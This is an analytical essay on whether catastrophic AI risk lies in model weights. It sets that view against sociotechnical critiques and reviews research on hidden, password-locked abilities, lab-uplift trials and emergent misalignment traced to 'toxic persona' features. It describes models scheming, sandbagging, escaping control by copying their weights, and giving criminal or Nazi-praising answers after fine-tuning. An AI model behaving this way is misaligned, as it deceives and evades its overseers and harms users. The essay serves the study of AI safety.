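# The Case That Catastrophic AI Risk Is Carried by Model Weights

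## The claim and the critique it answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. Defenders of the weights argument hold that the weights carry the gravest dangers from AI, which they take to be attacks that kill many people with a model's help and AI agents that permanently escape human control. They argue that the abilities and goals that would make a model dangerous are in its weights and go wherever the weights go, whereas most of the protections around the model stay where they are. Developers therefore have to make the model itself tend to act as intended, which is called alignment, even if they also need other protections, they conclude.

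The argument is a reply to the sociotechnical critique, which comes from scholars who study technologies together with the people and institutions that use them. They object that nobody can judge a model safe on its own, since the same model may do good in one setting and harm in another. Their critique depends on a distinction between a model and the system around it.

### Weights, models and systems

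Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of connected nodes. Each node multiplies each incoming number by the strength of its connection, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. These connection strengths are called weights, and they are learned in training rather than written by hand. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and that the network develops its own ways of representing the information in the data as a result.

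If θ is the list of weights and L(θ) is the size of the model's errors on a batch of examples, one step of training replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the errors grow fastest, and η is a small step size. Each step tends to make the model slightly less wrong, and the developer repeats it an enormous number of times.

Developers do this in two main stages. In pre-training, they run the procedure over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result using selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Both stages change the same list of numbers, θ, so it contains what a model learns about chemistry in pre-training as well as any tendency to refuse to discuss nerve agents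 that it acquires in post-training.

After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, and the developer stores them as a file. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison.

A file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, and people usually use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Other systems add filters that block harmful requests or replies. For models that take actions as well as generate text, the most important addition is the harness (some authors call it a scaffold), the software that gives a model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Anthropic, the company that makes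 the Claude models, noted in engineering guidance from January 2026 that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. Its coding product, Claude Code, is a harness for Claude models.

A stricter definition comes from de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, who compares the model to a draught horse and the harness to its tack. A system counts as an agent harness, for de Macedo, only if it has four elements:

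- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result
- tools through which it can perceive and change something outside itself
- active management of what enters and leaves the text the model works from
- at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that does not rely on the model's obedience

The tools extend what a model can do and the controls restrain it, so one piece of software serves both purposes.

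Researchers can measure how much a harness matters by holding the weights constant and changing everything else. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) collects several such comparisons, all with models that are now old. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a harness made for that test and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with an optimised one. A tenfold difference from identical weights makes it hard to judge a model's abilities from the model alone.

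External reviewers made a similar point about a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). DeepMind had argued that its models were safe because they were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes. The reviewers replied in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the base model is only part of the system whose safety matters, and that abilities relevant to scheming might emerge from the whole agent stack.

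Other protections are separate from any agent and its harness: the accounts and rules that decide who may use a model, the staff who monitor that use, the law, and the defences of potential targets. Copying the weights affects each of these very differently.

| Part of the setting | Example | What happens when someone copies the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge of chemistry; a trained habit of refusing certain requests | They go with the copy, though the new holder can retrain them |
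| Harness | Tools, memory, permissions | It stays behind, but the new holder can write another |
| Developer's controls | Filters, monitoring, account bans | They stay behind |
| Society's defences | Criminal law, email scanners, laboratory suppliers' checks | They remain in force, whichever copy an attacker uses |

### The sociotechnical critique

An influential statement of the critique came from the study of fairness in algorithms. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) examined research on building fairness into machine-learning models. They argued that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that it is an "abstraction error" to ascribe them to a tool inside such a system while leaving out the social setting.

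Their main example is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its designers may guarantee that, if courts apply certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But judges make the decisions, and they only sometimes follow the scores. If a judge departs from the scores more readily for one group than for another, the guarantee may be worthless, even though the program works as intended. A guarantee about outcomes would also need a model of the judge.

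Safety engineers reason in much the same way about physical harm. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that the same humanoid robot needs quite different protections in a care home, where it touches frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. They apply the same reasoning to a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, which AI developers treat as a danger sign. The copies might waste electricity producing pictures of cats, or do good by searching for signs of cancer. They write that, from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering, nobody can assess the risk outside the application. They do not dismiss developers' work on models, though, and most of their paper is about ways to combine the two approaches.

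The newest and most combative statement of the critique is *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy. It draws on decades of research into disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Researchers in that tradition treat safety as an emergent property, which arises from how parts interact and can't be found by inspecting any single part. Accidents can happen even when every component works to specification. Boeing, for instance, argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

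Kroll and colleagues treat alignment as a property of components, like robustness and benchmark scores. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety on their own. They also object to describing risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, particularly when it concerns hypothetical future systems, because they think this distracts from how real organisations cause harm.

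### Misuse and missing context

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the critique to large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, in an essay called *AI safety is not a model property*. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, no one can ask or answer a question about AI safety at the level of the model alone. Their reason concerns what information a model has, which is more specific than the general point that context matters.

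They start with phishing, which means sending emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. Language models write persuasive phishing emails, as they found in their own small tests. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment or follow a link. The harmful part is the attachment or web page, which the person requesting the email need not show the model. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, which would also block every marketer and office worker who uses it honestly.

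The difficulty remains as models become more intelligent. Suppose a marketer and a fraudster send identical requests, and the model has no other information about them. It computes its reply from its weights and the request text, so it refuses both with the same probability r. At r = 0 it helps both, at r = 1 it refuses both, and at any value in between it obstructs honest users as often as dishonest ones. Better training can change r, but it cannot make r differ between two people who send the same message.

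Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules. Developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but the fraudster in the phishing case doesn't get the model to break any rule it could reasonably follow.

They find the same pattern in disinformation. A propagandist could use a model that never stated falsehoods to summarise true news stories, then add a misleading frame. True but misleading posts can do more damage than false ones, and research they cite put the difference at fifty times for vaccine hesitancy. On biological weapons, they argue that the relevant information is already on the internet, that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the agent, and that most questions a would-be attacker asks are about synthetic biology in general.

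The biological example has become less convincing than the phishing one. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add, however, that it is still hard to tell how much material obstacles limit attackers.

The phishing example is also limited because it assumes that a person divides the work and gives the model only the innocent part. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves foresaw AI systems that could run an entire complex attack, from gathering information on social media to hiding the traces. An agent that does the whole job handles the malicious page as well as the email, so it has the context that a model writing only the email lacks, and training it to refuse makes sense again. A careful attacker can remove that context by splitting the job among separate sessions.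 The argument then still holds, but the attack takes more effort and time.

Because the model lacks this context, the authors conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside it, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work the same whether a human or a machine wrote the message. The authors also see promise in monitoring by the companies that host models, because an analyst who reviews an account after hundreds of requests has far more information than a model judging a single one.

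If the defences are outside the model anyway, it may matter less whether a developer keeps the model closed or publishes its weights. The authors propose to settle that case by case by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. They judge the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for sexual images of people who have not consented. They also argue that testers should stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and should use their attacks to give defenders early warning.

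The authors limited their claim in ways that people quoting the title tend to leave out. The essay is mainly about misuse by people. The authors think its reasoning also applies, less strongly, to many other failures, including accidents, bias and reward hacking (in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted). They want developers to train models to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful regardless of how they are used, such as sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted text. They also say that aligning models is not useless.

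A footnote to the essay explains that the authors had first listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception. A reader objected that the model cannot know whether the person in the picture consented, which makes the case an instance of the rule. The authors agreed, but noted that many developers sensibly refuse all such images anyway, because a blanket refusal blocks little legitimate use. Missing context therefore does not by itself rule out a defence inside the model, but developers must weigh the harm prevented against the legitimate use lost, and that balance varies with the subject. Refusing all emails would be absurd, but refusing detailed help with a small set of dangerous laboratory techniques might not be, if few people need it and the possible harm is very large.

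Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes on AI and law, takes a similar position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply published that May. He agrees with much of the essay but objects that its claim is too broad. He argues that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong at the level of the system or its deployment, and no blanket rule can replace skill in choosing among them. This shifts the question slightly, from where safety resides to where a developer should act, which is useful because people can agree on where to act while disagreeing about what safety is a property of. Defenders of the weights argument want to show something stronger than "sometimes": that work on the model is indispensable for the most dangerous models.

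### The weights argument in premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Dangerous capability is a property of the weights.
2. Misaligned goals are a property of the weights too.
3. Weights can leave their setting by release, by theft or through the model's own actions, and external safeguards stay behind.
4. A capable enough agent could defeat those safeguards even where they are in place.
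5. Therefore model-level alignment is necessary.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it well and gives it enough computing time. This definition is consistent with the harness results above, because a poor harness can hide an ability that a better one brings out. The claim in (1) is that no harness could bring out much that training had not put there. A misaligned goal is a stable tendency to pursue outcomes that neither the developer nor the users intended. It concerns propensity, meaning how often a model tends to do something in given circumstances, rather than whether it can. External safeguards are all the protections outside the weights, including monitoring, isolation and law. Model-level alignment is training that makes the model itself tend to act as intended.

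Two scenarios support the conclusion. In the first, the weights end up on a computer where nobody runs the developer's filters or watches the logs, so the only protection left is whatever training built into the model. In the second, the weights stay where they are, but the agent gets past the filters and monitors. In both scenarios, "necessary" applies only if the developer builds a model with the capabilities in (1), since not building one would also avoid the danger.

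The clause about safeguards staying behind is too strong, because it is true only of the developer's own controls. The email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor favour protect their users against every copy of every model, released or stolen, and so do criminal law and the checks that laboratory suppliers make. Alignment travels with the weights but need not last, because whoever holds the file can train the model further. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download. The first route is therefore weaker against a determined thief, who can strip the alignment out, than against a model that copies itself elsewhere and has no reason to change its own goals.

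Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back, includes elements of both the claim and the critique. They argue that this outcome requires capability and a propensity to use it against human intentions. Its likelihood and severity then depend on the environment: how critical the systems the AI interacts with are, what channels it has to the outside world, and what permissions it has. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy its own weights that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for such scenarios but were improving in the relevant areas.

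### Two different threats

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different dangers in mind. In the phishing case, the danger comes from a person using an obedient model that doesn't know what the email is for. Defenders of the weights argument are most concerned about a model with a purpose of its own, such as avoiding being shut down, which doesn't need to be told what its actions are for. Developers may find such an aim hard to detect or train away, but the missing-context argument gives no reason to think they must fail, because the aim they need to change is in the weights.

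People on the other side of the debate have noticed the mismatch. A commenter on the essay *six thoughts on ai safety* found it strange to dwell on models refusing harmful requests, because they thought misuse through a developer's online service was a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor later addressed the other danger too. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they called superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

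The two positions conflict over published and stolen weights, because the likely wrongdoers in those cases are people. If society's own defences are good enough, a released model adds little danger even though the developer has lost its controls. That loss matters a great deal where the defences are weak, as they may be against a new pathogen. Whether they are good enough has to be judged separately for each threat, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended.

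The two sides disagree less about alignment than their slogans suggest. The sociotechnical critics deny that aligning a model guarantees its use will be safe, and the judge who overrides the risk score and the airliner with the borrowed subsystem are good evidence for this. Defenders of the weights argument claim that a sufficiently capable model must be aligned for its use to be safe. These claims can both be true, just as sound brakes are necessary for a safe journey but not sufficient. Kroll and colleagues come close to the weights argument's conclusion when they call component properties such as alignment necessary for responsible design. They disagree with an earlier premise, that a machine with aims of its own is a danger worth planning for.

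## Dangerous capability as a property of the trained model

Premise 1 is that dangerous capability is a property of the weights. The harness results above seem to be evidence against it, but whether they are depends on what "capability" means.

### Capability as a maximum

Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition, because it concerns what a thing would do in suitable conditions, including conditions that never arise. A model's capability at a task is a disposition too. It is the best performance that anyone could get from fixed weights by varying the harness and the computing power spent on the answer:

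C(θ) = max S(θ, h, b), over all h in H and all b ≤ B

Here θ is the list of weights, h is a harness with its prompts and tools, and H is the set of harnesses under consideration. The variable b is the computing power the model uses while working on the task, and B is the most the user can afford. S is the score, such as the share of attempts that succeed, and "max" means the highest score from any permitted combination of h and b.

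In the software-bug comparison, GPT-4 fixed 2.7% of the bugs with the early harness and 28.3% with the other. If H contains only these two harnesses, C is 28.3%, and the lower figure shows only that the early harness was poor. Adding a third harness to H might raise C or leave it unchanged, but could not reduce it.

Both H and B need limits, or every model would count as capable of everything. If a harness could contain a second, stronger model, even the weakest weights would count as having the stronger model's capabilities. With unlimited computing, a program that typed at random, paired with a checker, would eventually write any piece of malicious software. So H should exclude harnesses that would do as well without the model, and B should be an amount that a plausible user could spend. This makes a small concession to the sociotechnical critics, because a government and a lone attacker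 may then get different capabilities from the same file.

### Capability, propensity and harm

A model may be able to do something yet almost never do it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists ability and tendency as separate groups of possible sources of very large-scale risk. A third group covers affordances (what a model's situation allows it to do) and other circumstances.

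| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Attacking computer systems; helping with biological or chemical weapons; evading human oversight |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent; lawlessness; seeking power |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools; the level of human oversight; how the developer releases the model; the balance between attackers and defenders |

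Harm usually requires something from more than one row. Suppose a model could design a dangerous virus but refuses nearly every request to do so, and none of its users has a laboratory. The model has the capability but has hurt nobody. If someone trains the refusals away, the capability stays the same while the risk goes up.

The third group contains much of what the sociotechnical critics care about, and it shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. Skill at finding software flaws would threaten no one if there were no flaws left to find, so whether an ability is dangerous depends partly on the world's defences, and only the ability itself can be in the weights. Defenders of the argument can accept this without weakening it much if they restate the premise to say that the abilities that make a model dangerous, given existing defences, are in its weights.

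### Abilities that training hides

Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from models that seem to lack an ability and turn out to have it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully restore the hidden ability without the password. Sometimes it also unlocked other abilities hidden behind different passwords.

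A few demonstrations contain far too little information to teach a model to program from scratch. The ability must already have been in the weights, and the extra training changed whether the model used it. Retraining produces new weights, so a maximum taken over harnesses alone doesn't include retrained versions. But anyone who has the weights can retrain them, so for released or stolen weights it makes sense to count lightly retrained versions too.

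The researchers had hidden these abilities themselves and had good demonstrations available. When they could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still often recovered the abilities. But they warned that recovery might be unreliable if a model's hidden skills exceeded those of its testers, because nobody could then write the demonstrations. This is a problem for the weights argument, whose defenders worry most about such models. If testers fail to draw out an ability in one of them, they have weaker grounds for saying that it is absent.

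Ordinary safety training appears to hide abilities in a similar way. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should treat limits on capability as a separate goal from alignment, distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. They conclude from earlier experiments that training on examples of good behaviour, or on people's preferences between answers, mostly suppresses. Even "unlearning", which aims to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, can leave traces from which the knowledge later re-emerges. (Developers can also try to keep an ability from forming, by removing dangerous texts from the training data.)

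Abilities can also go unused when nobody has hidden them. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects, each cut off where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The agents interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. Yet one-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to apply. This is weaker evidence than the password experiments, because an expert's hint supplies some of the judgement the test is meant to measure.

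### Harnesses and thinking time

To find out how much of a score comes from the weights, researchers would ideally run several models in each of several harnesses. The usual league tables cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the harness. In LabBench, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash met only 18% of the criteria, less than half the leaders' share, but each agent ran in its own vendor's harness, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the weights.

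No experiment is needed to show that a model with random numbers in place of trained weights would solve nothing, even in the best available harness. Trained weights in the same harness may solve a great deal. The harness therefore matters only in combination with the weights. This supports the idea of a ceiling but doesn't show how far below the ceiling a typical user works.

Part of a model's apparent ability also depends on how much computing power is used for each answer. Developers now let models generate many intermediate steps before answering, a technique known as inference-time scaling, which leaves the weights unchanged. Bengio and colleagues report that it has brought particularly large gains on harder problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. More time does not guarantee a better result, however. In LabBench, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and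 Claude Opus 5.5 took 35, for practically the same score.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if developers get most of their progress from computing at the time of use, it matters less who has the weights, because a thief or a downloader would also need a great many chips to get the best performance from them. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training would also miss much of what makes a model powerful. In the formula's terms, someone who has the weights but a low B can get much less capability from them than a rich laboratory can.

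How reassuring this is depends on the threat. An escaped AI agent would need continuous computing to run thousands of copies of itself, while an attacker who needs one good answer to one hard question would need the extra computing only once. Ord described a second possibility that favours premise 1. Developers can use the extra computing during training, by having a model think for a long time and then training it to reach the same answers quickly. The gains are then stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets them too.

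### The laboratory objection

If the hard steps in making a biological weapon are physical, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a model's knowledge of biology may add little danger, because the user still has to carry out those steps.

AI models already did very well on written tests in 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But such questions come from experts, who know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether beginners could use the same knowledge to get results in the lab.

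The study had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous topics. The participants worked without guidance in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one that researchers use to deliver genes into cells. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

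The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

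That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial was also too small given the success rates that occurred. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the central tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on beginners, but only weak evidence of no effect.

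Novices do much better with a model on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The multiplier makes the gain sound somewhat larger than it was, since the commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts the raw accuracies at about 5% without a model and 17% with one. Models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them. This matters more for premise 1, because the user is in effect part of the harness, and here the users often made the results worse.

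This suggests that either poor manual skill or poor advice could explain the laboratory result. To investigate, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with picking the right fragments from a bank of 17, a choice that needs no manual skill.

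The success rate for the manual part of the task rises from 21% to 41% when only participants whose last attempt used the right fragments and the right joining method are counted. In the trial's original coding, 56 participants in the model group had asked for the right fragments and only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong fragments along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method for joining the pieces. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded.

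The higher figure may be an overestimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled with their hands. Still, much of the failure happened before anyone handled the DNA, at a step where Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. Premise 1 predicts such differences between models on the same problem. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a repeat of the trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

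The hands-on part may be less of a barrier than the objection assumes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, classify laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which many people already have, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

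The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, which surprised the trial's designers, who had expected that task to depend on skills people learn from a mentor. But very few participants in either group completed all three central tasks, even though the trial provided the equipment and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain those and also combine the steps into one process, which the trial did not require.

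Trained scientists report a similar unevenness. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Part of the reason may be that laboratory work routinely involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes.

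The objection therefore defeats a crude version of premise 1, on which a model that knows enough virology is by itself a biological weapon. The ability to make a pathogen belongs to a person, a laboratory and a model together. But the quality of the model's advice depends heavily on its weights, and can determine whether the person and laboratory succeed. The objection has little force for cyberattacks, which an agent with suitable tools can carry out itself without physical materials.

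### Why the known ceiling can rise

The maximum in the definition runs over every harness anyone could build within the limits of H, but a developer about to release a model can try only those that already exist. Let Hₜ be the set of harnesses people have invented by date t, and Cₜ(θ) the best score any of them can get from the weights. As people invent more harnesses, Cₜ(θ) can only rise or stay the same, even though the weights have not changed. Cheaper computing has the same effect, because a given budget buys more of it.

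This is partly why safety engineers find AI models hard to certify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify what an aircraft or a reactor should do before they build it, whereas developers discover a model's capabilities after training. Retraining and new harnesses then change the risks again, so the paper argues that the case for a model's safety needs continual updating.

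Biology is a likely example. Scientists already use specialised software to design proteins and analyse genes, and most of it takes expertise to operate. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents based on language models can manage the first steps of using such software, which could reduce the expertise needed. A harness built around these tools might get much more from existing weights than a chat window does. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result of their own trial as an estimate of the worst case or of what models could do with better tools.

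To deal with this problem, the European code requires developers who sign it to test their riskiest models with at least as much skill in drawing out abilities as likely misusers have, and to vary the harness, computing power and training. For most of the risks it covers, the code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time. That is reasonable for a company with a product to launch, but people who obtain the weights can keep experimenting for years.

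Premise 1 therefore holds in a qualified form. For a given set of tools and a given budget, the weights limit what anyone can get from a model, and testers at release know only a lower bound on that limit. If someone later finds a way to get more out of the model, a company that runs it on its own computers can restrict access or withdraw it, but a company that has published the weights can no longer do either.

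## Misaligned goals as a property of the trained model

Premise 2 makes the same claim about goals that premise 1 makes about capabilities. If a model pursues outcomes that nobody intended, the cause is in its weights, and it will keep pursuing them wherever the weights go. The definition used to defend premise 1, a maximum over harnesses, doesn't work for goals. Most models will pursue a harmful aim under some instructions, if only because they obey them, so a maximum over instructions would make every obedient model misaligned. A claim about goals must be about what a model tends to do in circumstances that are likely to arise.

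Some people doubt that weights contain goals at all. One, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action."

### Three meanings of "goal"

Once training ends, the weights fix a function. Call everything in front of the model its context, c. This includes its instructions, its tools and any messages from other agents. For each possible action a, the function gives

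p(a | c, θ),

the probability that a model with weights θ does a in context c. Someone who places a goal "in the weights" is therefore making a claim about this function, or about the machinery inside the network that computes it. The claim could be any of these:

- **An explicit aim.** The network represents an outcome internally, such as its own survival, and chooses actions because they lead there. Altering the representation would change what the model pursues.
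- **A stable tendency.** The model acts towards the unintended outcome in most situations, however its instructions vary and whatever goes on inside it.
- **A conditional rule.** The model pursues different aims in different contexts. It might be helpful in an ordinary chat and destructive when the prompt contains a particular cue.

Premise 2 as stated relies on the model having a stable tendency. The premise would be more alarming if the model had an explicit aim, because a model that represents an outcome can search for new ways to reach it in settings its developers never tried. It would be weaker if the model followed a conditional rule, since the danger would depend partly on whoever sets the context.

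### Broad effects of narrow training

The best evidence for the premise comes from experiments that keep the questions the same and change only the weights. Betley and colleagues (2025) began this line of work with *Emergent Misalignment*, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not told about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

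Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and one on the same flawed code but with users requesting the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the flawed code cannot have been the whole cause. The researchers suggested that a harmless request explains why the assistant writes flawed code, without any need for malice.

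*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, found the same effect beyond programming. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with right or wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, as measured on 44 test prompts, while training it on right answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

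Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and never sees a bad answer to copy. Scores seem to carry too little information to describe a malicious character from scratch, so the researchers took the result as a sign that the model already had some representation of one, which training could easily reach.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Since the questions stayed the same, the change must have come from the weights. Intent therefore does not come only from the prompt, at least if "intent" means something behavioural tests can detect.

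But these tests mostly count what a model writes in answer to provocative questions, which is different from working towards an outcome. The effect also varies considerably from one test question to another, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the usual practice of reporting a single overall rate, since this hides which behaviours produce it.

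### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. The state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, h, and each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of such lists. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, ranked the features by how much more active they were in the fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates.

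To test whether each candidate caused the behaviour, they then replaced h with h + sv while the model was running. A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. Ten features had the most control over misalignment, and they named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

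Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models, and weakening them brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen characters that the model learned in pre-training.

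A model trained on bad car advice can learn to give bad car advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, but they had to add a special term to the training objective to obtain this narrow solution. Training tends to produce the broad solution instead, because it fits the training data with lower error and survives small disturbances better.

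These experiments don't show that the features amount to an explicit aim. The features do have causal power, which is part of what the explicit reading requires, but they represent a type of character, and a stock villain has no particular plan. None of the experiments shows a model comparing actions by how well they serve a represented outcome. Features also give only partial control. *Activation Steering* pushed its misaligned Llama model towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, and the misaligned share fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

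### From cheating to sabotage

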